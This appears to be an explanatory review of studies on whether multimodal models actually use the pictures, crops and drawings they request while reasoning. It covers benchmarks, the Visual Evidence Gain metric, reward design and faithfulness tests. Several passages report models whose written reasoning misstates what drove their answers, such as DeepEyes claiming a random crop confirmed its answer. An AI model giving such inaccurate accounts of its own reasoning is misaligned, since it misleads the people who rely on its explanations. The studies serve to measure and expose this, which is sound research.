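The models nearly always asked for something relevant. Whether they used the result varied more, and greater use did not mean higher accuracy. Qwen used its pictures the most and had the lowest accuracy, while Gemini used them the least and had the highest. Corrupted pictures also changed Gemini's answers the least. In the computer-generated scenes, the loss from corruption rose from 3.5 points in runs with an uptake of 0 to 15.5 points in runs with an uptake of 1. The other problems showed no such clear trend.

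Yan and colleagues call rendering the clearest bottleneck. Faithfulness averaged 0.61, mainly because 65% of the pictures only partly matched the request and scored 0.5. Another 29% were fully faithful, and 6% scored 0.

### Would an exact renderer help?

A browser draws an SVG page exactly as the code specifies. Whether such a canvas would remove this bottleneck depends on which kind of renderer the study used. According to the appendix, the renderer received only the current image and the model's structured request, not the correct answer. Yan and colleagues never name it, but it was probably an ordinary drawing program, since requests have fields for details such as opacity and rounded corners, the renderer silently ignores invalid style settings, and the paper lists "learned rendering mechanisms" as future work.

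If it was, many unfaithful pictures must have come from the model's own coordinates. In one run, Gemini had to identify what an object was made of, but the mark landed on a different object. A browser would have put the mark in the same wrong place. The boxes in Google's wrench-counting example had the same weakness.

An exact renderer helps more when the figure already exists as code, as it did in Visual Sketchpad's geometry problems, or as named elements on a canvas. But most See2Think problems start from an image without code, so the model would first have to redraw it correctly.

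The results also set a rough limit on what better rendering could achieve. This table compares the planned and shown conditions for all four models, using counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Faithfulness | Runs | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 285 | 23 | 41 | −18 |
| 0.5 | 3,140 | about 304 | about 334 | −30 |
| 1 | 1,375 | 121 | 121 | 0 |

Unfaithful pictures lowered accuracy, but fully faithful ones brought no net gain over planning alone. If every picture had done as well as the faithful ones, the models would have recovered the 48 lost answers, or one percentage point. This estimate is rough, because faithful pictures may be more common on certain kinds of problem, but it suggests that an exact renderer would mainly prevent losses. To gain from their drawings, the models would also have to choose more useful ones or read them better.

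### What people found when they checked

The judge received the correct answer along with the model's, so it could tell which runs had failed, which may have influenced its scores. Two people reviewed its judgments on 240 runs, deliberately including many doubtful cases. They rated the faithfulness scores at least partly reasonable 92.9% of the time and fully reasonable 70.2% of the time, but one reviewer found 83.8% fully reasonable and the other only 56.7%. The faithfulness scores had the lowest approval of all the judgments they checked, and the claim of a rendering bottleneck depends on them.

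People also checked whether the change in each of 120 corrupted pictures was actually wrong, relevant and plausible, whether the picture still fitted the requested action, and whether the rest of the image was intact. Only 68 pictures (56.7%) failed none of these criteria, and another 26 failed one.

On the 68 good corruptions, the models got 23 answers right, compared with 29 when they saw the intended pictures, a drop of 8.8 percentage points. On the 26 with one failure, they got 13 right with the corrupted pictures and 10 with the intended ones. These samples are small, but they suggest that the main results understate how much a well-made wrong picture can lower accuracy. Yan and colleagues list as limitations the uneven quality of the corruptions, the small number of models, and possible errors from the renderer and the automatic judge.

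### MIRA: correct pictures made by people

The models in See2Think saw only drawings they had requested themselves, so the study can't show what they would do with really good ones. MIRA, an older benchmark from *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025), supplies good drawings, with 936 intermediate pictures for 546 problems of 20 kinds. In one kind of problem, a die rolls across a board and the solver has to add up the numbers that end up face down. Most people would want to sketch the die after each roll.

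Each model tried the problems in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step in text, and with the supplied pictures plus such an instruction. These are some of the results, in percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Direct | Text reasoning | Supplied pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.5 | 17.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.7 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| o3 | 16.4 | 14.1 | 23.4 |
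| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.9 | 13.8 | 18.9 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 12.2 | 13.3 | 14.9 |

None of the models reached 20% when answering directly, and reasoning in text lowered some of their scores. Zhou and colleagues report that the supplied pictures raised scores by a relative 33.7% on average, from 12.2% to 16.3%, so even with correct pictures the models failed about five problems in six.

The gains from correct pictures were also uneven. Among the commercial models, the average on physics problems rose from 20.7% with text reasoning to 40.0% with pictures, but on puzzles it rose only from 9.1% to 10.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse on problems about how things change step by step, falling from 17.2% when it answered directly to 10.1% with pictures.

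Zhou and colleagues also wrote a special prompt for each kind of problem. These prompts raised the commercial models' average by 1.4 points, compared with 4.7 for the pictures. They take this as a sign that some steps need visual information that text can't fully capture.

But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the pictures contain results that the prompts only explain how to get. In one problem, the model has to imagine a boundary around each of two groups of points and count the red points where the two areas overlap. The supplied picture already shows both boundaries, so only the counting remains. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the picture and the prompt aren't informationally equivalent. A fairer test would list the corners of both boundaries in words.

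*MentisOculi* includes a test of this kind, a puzzle in which the solver has to move vehicles out of the way so that a red one can leave a car park. Even the best models did far worse than people when they worked from a picture. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people when they instead received the exact position and size of every vehicle as text. The models could plan the moves but couldn't read the positions accurately enough from the image. This suggests that a canvas's source code may be more useful to the model than the render, yet Canvas-of-Thought normally leaves the current source out of the prompt.

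### Newer models on the same problems

MIRA's low scores are out of date. *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 363 of its problems without the supplied pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.3% answering directly and 37.2% with image tools. With tools, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 33.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 20.1%. These scores aren't strictly comparable with those on the full benchmark because the selection of problems differs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did better without the pictures than GPT-5 did with them.

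The paper's own method raised Gemini's score to 47.1%. It has the model write one program for each kind of problem and improve it on examples with known answers. When a new problem arrives, the program measures the image and computes the answer. To find a mirrored pattern, for example, it compares how well each candidate matches before and after the candidate is flipped. If the result passes the program's own reliability checks, the software submits it directly.

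Liu and colleagues also gave the program's result back to the model and let it write the answer. On the 71 MIRA problems this affected, the model changed seven correct results to wrong answers and corrected only one wrong result. So a model can answer wrongly even when it has accurate information and doesn't have to read it from a picture.

Self-made pictures can help on at least one kind of MIRA problem, in which the solver chooses the piece that fills a gap in an image. REIMAGIN, the system from *Reasoning with Image Generation*, has an image generator fill the gap, then uses a program to subtract the original image and isolate the missing piece. GPT-5's score rose from 29.5% to 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 37.2% to 42.3%. All these scores match whole numbers out of 78, so the test probably had 26 problems with three attempts each. If so, Gemini got only four more attempts right.

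Of 120 pictures checked across REIMAGIN's six tasks, 75% were faithful. The final answer was right 87% of the time when the picture was faithful and 43% when it was not. Hard problems probably lead to both bad pictures and wrong answers, so the pictures may not account for the whole difference. Better evidence that picture quality matters comes from questions about room layout, where generating ten pictures and keeping the most faithful raised Gemini's score from 53.3% to 59.0% with no other change to its reasoning.

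### The gap between supplied and self-made drawings

See2Think and MIRA used different problems and models, so subtracting one study's scores from the other's wouldn't show how much a model loses by making its own drawings. Dong, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generation and Accuracy*, measured this directly on 600 geometry problems that call for an extra line or other addition to the figure. In percentages of correct answers:

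| Model | No drawing | Self-made drawing | Supplied drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with a separate image generator | 69.8 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with a separate image editor | 43.0 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| SenseNova-U1-8B, which paints its own | 43.8 | 37.3 | 50.8 |

Correct drawings helped the two small models, but making their own left them worse off than not drawing at all. GPT-5.4 lost only 1.5 points by making its own drawings. It also had little to gain, since even drawings checked by experts added just 3.3 points to its score without drawings.

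Poor rendering doesn't explain the whole gap. Whoever supplies a drawing has already decided which line to add and where it goes, and a model with an exact renderer would still have to work out both. Nearly all the drawings requested in See2Think were relevant, but a relevant drawing may only highlight a relevant angle, which is much easier than finding the one line that makes a proof work.

Models would still have trouble reading the drawings even if the drawings were correct. *MentisOculi* gave models correct pictures in place of the ones they had generated while reasoning. Accuracy rose on all five kinds of puzzle, but on the two that involve folding, Gemini's image-generating models only caught up with their text-only counterparts.

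Dong and colleagues then trained SenseNova-U1-8B to read figures, add to them and reason with the result. Using its own drawings, the model scored about 62.6% after training, up 25.3 points. Before training, replacing its own drawings with supplied ones had raised its score by only 13.5 points, to 50.8%, so better drawings alone can explain at most 13.5 points of the improvement. The share of solutions with no reasoning errors rose by 43 points.

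## Auditing crop-and-zoom: does the returned image change the answer?

Cropping is much simpler than building a canvas because the model has nothing to draw or keep up to date, so results on cropping can't show how well canvases work. But cropping has given researchers the most detailed test of whether models use what a visual tool returns. Researchers can replace a crop with another part of the same image while keeping everything else the same. With open models, they can also measure how far the swap shifts the model towards a different answer.

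*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, published in August 2026, audits six small open models this way. A model that requests a crop may get new information from it, or it may answer from the original image, which it still has. Requesting a crop may also make the model more confident in the answer it was already likely to give, whatever the crop shows. We can't tell from an accuracy score which of these happened.

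### Tools on and tools off

The audit first compares each model with and without its tools on five benchmarks about small details in large images. Tools raised the score in 20 of the 30 comparisons, lowered it in seven and made no difference in three. Mini-o3 gained 21.3 percentage points on one benchmark, while DeepEyes did not improve on any.

Switching off the tools also meant replacing each model's usual instructions, which can affect the score. On V\*, one of the five benchmarks, Thyme scored 3 points higher with tools, although it made only about one call per ten questions. Crops could explain that gain only if roughly a third of those calls turned a wrong answer into a right one.

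### Replacing every crop

Next, the software returned a random part of the image whenever a model requested a crop. The model then continued as usual, so it could react to the wrong picture or try again. These are the percentages of correct answers on V\*:

| Model | Tools off | Tools on | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | not tested |
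| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | not tested |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

DeepEyes made about one call per question and did just as well with random crops as with the ones it requested. Thyme's small loss is weak evidence about whether the returned image changes the answer, because Thyme requested so few crops.

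Mini-o3's accuracy fell by 64.2 points, partly because it often ran out of calls before answering. It often detected that a crop didn't match its request and requested another, and 84.8% of its runs reached the limit of 12 calls. Runs that ended without an answer counted as wrong. In a control experiment, the software prompted models that reached the limit to answer immediately. This recovered 42.6 of the 60.7 points that Qwen3-VL-8B had lost, but only 13 of the 64.2 that Mini-o3 had lost.

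A lack of useful visual evidence, the audit's explanation for the remaining loss, can account for only a small part of it. Mini-o3 still had the original image, from which it scores 82.3% without any tools, so doing without useful crops should lower its score by about 5.5 points, but the score fell by 51.2. Most of that drop must come from the disruption caused by a series of irrelevant pictures or the forced ending. Ma, Zhang and colleagues found in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) that taking tools away can itself do harm. When they described the crop tool to Qwen3-VL-8B but forbade its use, the model scored 13 points lower on average than when they didn't mention the tool.

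Plausible but wrong images lowered accuracy more than obviously broken ones, at least for the Qwen models. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when the software returned black rectangles, about twice its score with random crops. When asked what a glove was made of, Qwen3-VL-8B received a black rectangle, wrote an apology for the technical issue and answered correctly from the original image. DeepEyes received random coloured dots instead of its crop and wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material", as if the crop had confirmed it. Its answer, rubber, was correct, but anyone reading the run would have thought the crop supported it.

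### Visual Evidence Gain

The audit's most precise test replaces a single crop and keeps everything before it fixed. Yan and colleagues could only compare final answers in See2Think. The audit instead reads the probabilities the model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. It calculates the gap

g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

If the model gives the correct option 60% and its strongest rival 30%, the gap is 0.3. The audit measures it before the call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a random crop. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the difference between the two improvements:

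VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before)

Anything that the call does regardless of the picture appears in both brackets and cancels out. These are the average values on V\*:

DeepEyes: 0.412 − 0.359 = 0.053

Qwen3-VL-8B: 0.200 − 0.001 = 0.199

For DeepEyes, the gap widened by 0.412 after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random crop, so 87% of the improvement did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a random crop had almost no effect, and nearly all of the improvement came from what the real crop showed.

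A low VEG can also mean that the model's confidence was already high. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, the gap was above 0.95 before the crop, and the crop added nothing. In the other 36%, VEG averaged 0.55. DeepEyes had room to improve in 63% of its calls, but VEG averaged only 0.10 in those.

VEG can also be negative. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it averaged 0.28 in correct runs and −0.20 in wrong runs, so the real crops tended to push the model away from the correct answer in the wrong runs. This model uses its crops but sometimes misreads them.

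### Calling without looking, looking without planning

The audit names two ways in which models use the tool badly. In "calling without looking", the model requests a crop that doesn't help, either because it was already sure of the answer or because no crop in the run raised VEG to at least 0.01. In "looking without planning", a crop helps, but the model keeps requesting more after it is sure or runs into the limit. The audit calls the remaining runs with tool calls "calibrated". On V\*, the percentages of runs are:

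| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 |

The label "calling without looking" is misleading for much of what it covers. DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have almost the same share of these runs, but random crops didn't affect DeepEyes and badly hurt Qwen3-VL-8B, which mostly looked at crops it didn't need. The category also includes runs in which a crop misled the model. In Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong runs, even the best crop had an average VEG of −0.43, a large harmful effect, but the rule only checks whether VEG reached 0.01.

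The calibrated fifth of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs added 7.6 points to its accuracy, more than the net gain of 6.9 points across all runs. The audit concludes that a minority of runs produces most of the benefit, but this is partly true by definition, since a run counts as calibrated only if a crop moved the model towards the correct answer.

The models' written reasoning, which the rule doesn't use, supports the categories better. In about 58% of the runs labelled "calling without looking", the model stated its final answer before requesting the crop, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs. The same could happen on a canvas, where a model might settle on an angle and then draw a figure to match. Canvas-of-Thought would make this hard to detect because it discards the thoughts that would show whether the angle or the figure came first.

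### False words and false crops

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, took finished runs by DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, altered either the written reasoning or the crops, and had the model answer again. GPT-4o altered the reasoning by inserting a mistake that favoured a wrong option. Software altered the crops by moving them to a different part of the image.

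On V\*, false text lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 13.1 points, or 25 of the 191 questions. False crops lowered it by 1.05 points, or two questions. Pixel Reasoner lost 8.2 points with false text and 1.6 with false crops.

The comparison is likely to make text seem more influential than crops, for two reasons. The false text supported a particular wrong answer, whereas the moved crop only showed something irrelevant. Also, when Liu and colleagues replaced a crop, they kept the text the model had written after seeing the original crop, and that text may have described what the crop showed. The audit avoided this second problem by letting the models write new text after each random crop, and DeepEyes's results still didn't change. The conclusion that crops hardly matter seems safe, at least for that model.

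The text wasn't a reliable record of the reasoning either. DeepEyes still answered about 76% of the questions correctly when given a false version of its own argument, compared with 89.0% originally.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the crops contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o, seeing only DeepEyes's crops, answered 59.4% of the questions correctly, and people who checked the crops judged 56.5% sufficient. In roughly 30% of cases, DeepEyes was right even though its crops didn't show enough, presumably because it used the original image. A canvas can likewise accompany a correct answer without showing enough to establish it.

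### What training rewards

These models learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The audit's hypothesis is that both failures arise because the score depends only on the final answer. A correct attempt gets the same score whether it used information from its crop or ignored it, and unnecessary calls don't lower the score. Testing this hypothesis would, according to the audit, require training runs that differ only in how attempts are scored.

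Liu and colleagues had already done something close to that. They suspected a slightly different cause, namely rewards that encourage a model to include crops without checking whether the crops are any good. Starting from the same model, they trained with several rewards and measured how often the crops were sufficient on V\*:

| Reward | Crops sufficient (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer and format | 28.8 |
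| The same, plus a bonus designed to encourage cropping | 7.9 |
| The same, plus a reward for small, sufficient crops | 75.9 |

The reward clearly affects crop quality, and encouraging crops for their own sake made them worse. The size requirement was also necessary, because without it the model "cropped" the entire image, usually twice.

Better crops didn't make the model depend on them much more. After training with the third reward, its score fell by 3.7 points when it was given false crops and by 17.8 when it was given false text. Another model could answer from the crops alone three quarters of the time, but the trained model still relied mainly on its text and the original image.

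Ma and colleagues trained two models with a reward for correct answers only and tested them with and without the crop tool at 21 points during training. Over 70% of the change in accuracy also appeared without the tool. Training mostly made the tool less harmful, by reducing the number of questions a model got right without it and wrong with it. It did little to help the models solve the questions they still failed without the tool. A bonus for tool calls mainly changed how often the models called the tool. So rewarding only answers discourages some bad calls, but it seems a weak way to teach a model to get new information from a picture.

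Ma and colleagues also inspected 99 cases in which one of the trained models used the tool and was still wrong. In 52, it had cropped the wrong region. In 37, the crop showed the answer clearly enough for a person. The other ten crops were in the right place but too hard to read.

### Solved with tools, or solved anyway?

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* whether tools let a model solve problems it couldn't solve otherwise. They studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2 (the successor to DeepEyes), two models that write code to crop images or calculate. They compared each with the same model without tools, and with a model trained on similar material without tool calls.

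Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. These overlaps are weaker evidence against the tools than they appear, because having two alternatives makes it more likely that one of them succeeds. The direct comparison with the same model is more informative. On problems where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the tools turned 9.3% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.4% from right to wrong. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%, a net gain of about four questions out of 804.

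In one run, an agent asked to identify a glove's material wrote a program that loaded the original image and displayed it unchanged. Guo and colleagues had another model label what each tool call contributed. On text-reading tasks, 63.6% of DeepEyesV2's calls merely confirmed what DeepEyesV2 had already concluded, as did 56.6% on charts. *Act Wisely* (2026) also reports that many open models call tools when they could answer directly.

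To see which part of a tool call mattered, Guo and colleagues removed either the returned result or the code that had produced it:

| DeepEyesV2 on | Complete call | Code without result | Result without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 82.2 | 83.8 | 81.7 |
| MathVerse | 52.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| DynaMath | 57.6 | 57.5 | 48.4 |

On DynaMath, a set of maths problems, DeepEyesV2 did just as well without seeing what its code returned. The researchers who ran this test conclude that the format of the call accounts for much of the model's behaviour. But code for a maths problem can contain much of the solution, such as the equation to solve, so writing the code may itself have helped the model reason.

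This matters for a canvas because a call to draw a line also states the line's coordinates. A model could calculate an angle from those coordinates without using the rendered image. The drawing would then correctly show what the model was working on, even though the image contributed nothing to the answer.

### Can a picture explain an answer?

A picture can justify an answer even if the model didn't use it to reach that answer. In the triangle-counting problem, for example, anyone can check the finished drawing against the question and confirm the answer of 10. That check is worthwhile even if the model never looked at the drawing, but it doesn't show how the model reached 10.

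Crops that change the answer are often good explanations of it. Ma and colleagues' human reviewers and Gemini 3 Pro agreed that the crop had helped in a way that made sense to a person in 174 of the 187 cases where cropping corrected Qwen3-VL-8B's answer. They agreed in 52 of 82 such cases for the other model the team trained, which had no earlier practice with the tool. But someone reading a single run can't tell whether the crop changed the answer.

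A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether an image changed its answer either. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed one object from each of several thousand images and tested eight open models on the images before and after. If the written reasoning were a good guide, models would mention the object mainly when removing it changed their answer probabilities. The correlation between mentions and these changes was weak, averaging 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. It was higher, at 0.30 and 0.26, when the models answered first and explained afterwards.

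A statement such as "looking at the image" is also poor evidence that a model checked anything. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) placed one false sentence about the image at the start of a model's reasoning, for example that a black cap was red. They tested ten open models on questions about everyday scenes that each model could answer without interference. On average, the models corrected the error in 50% of cases, compared with 86% when a written description replaced the image. The models that accepted the false sentence still attended to the right object but almost never questioned the claim. Beginning the false sentence with "Looking at the image" made the models even less likely to correct the error.

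Results ranged from 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84% for Gemma-4-26B, so stronger models may do much better. But when a canvas holds both a note and a drawing, a reader shouldn't assume the model compared them.

Changing a picture and running the model again can show whether the picture affected the answer. VEG requires token probabilities, which companies often withhold, and with OpenAI's o3 outsiders couldn't replace the crops either. A canvas is easier to test this way because the developer's own software renders it and can return an altered picture even to a closed model. In Canvas-of-Thought, the model can also get coordinates from the action record, so a proper test would have to alter the render and the record separately. If only the altered record changed the answer, the model would have been relying on the recorded actions rather than the rendered picture.
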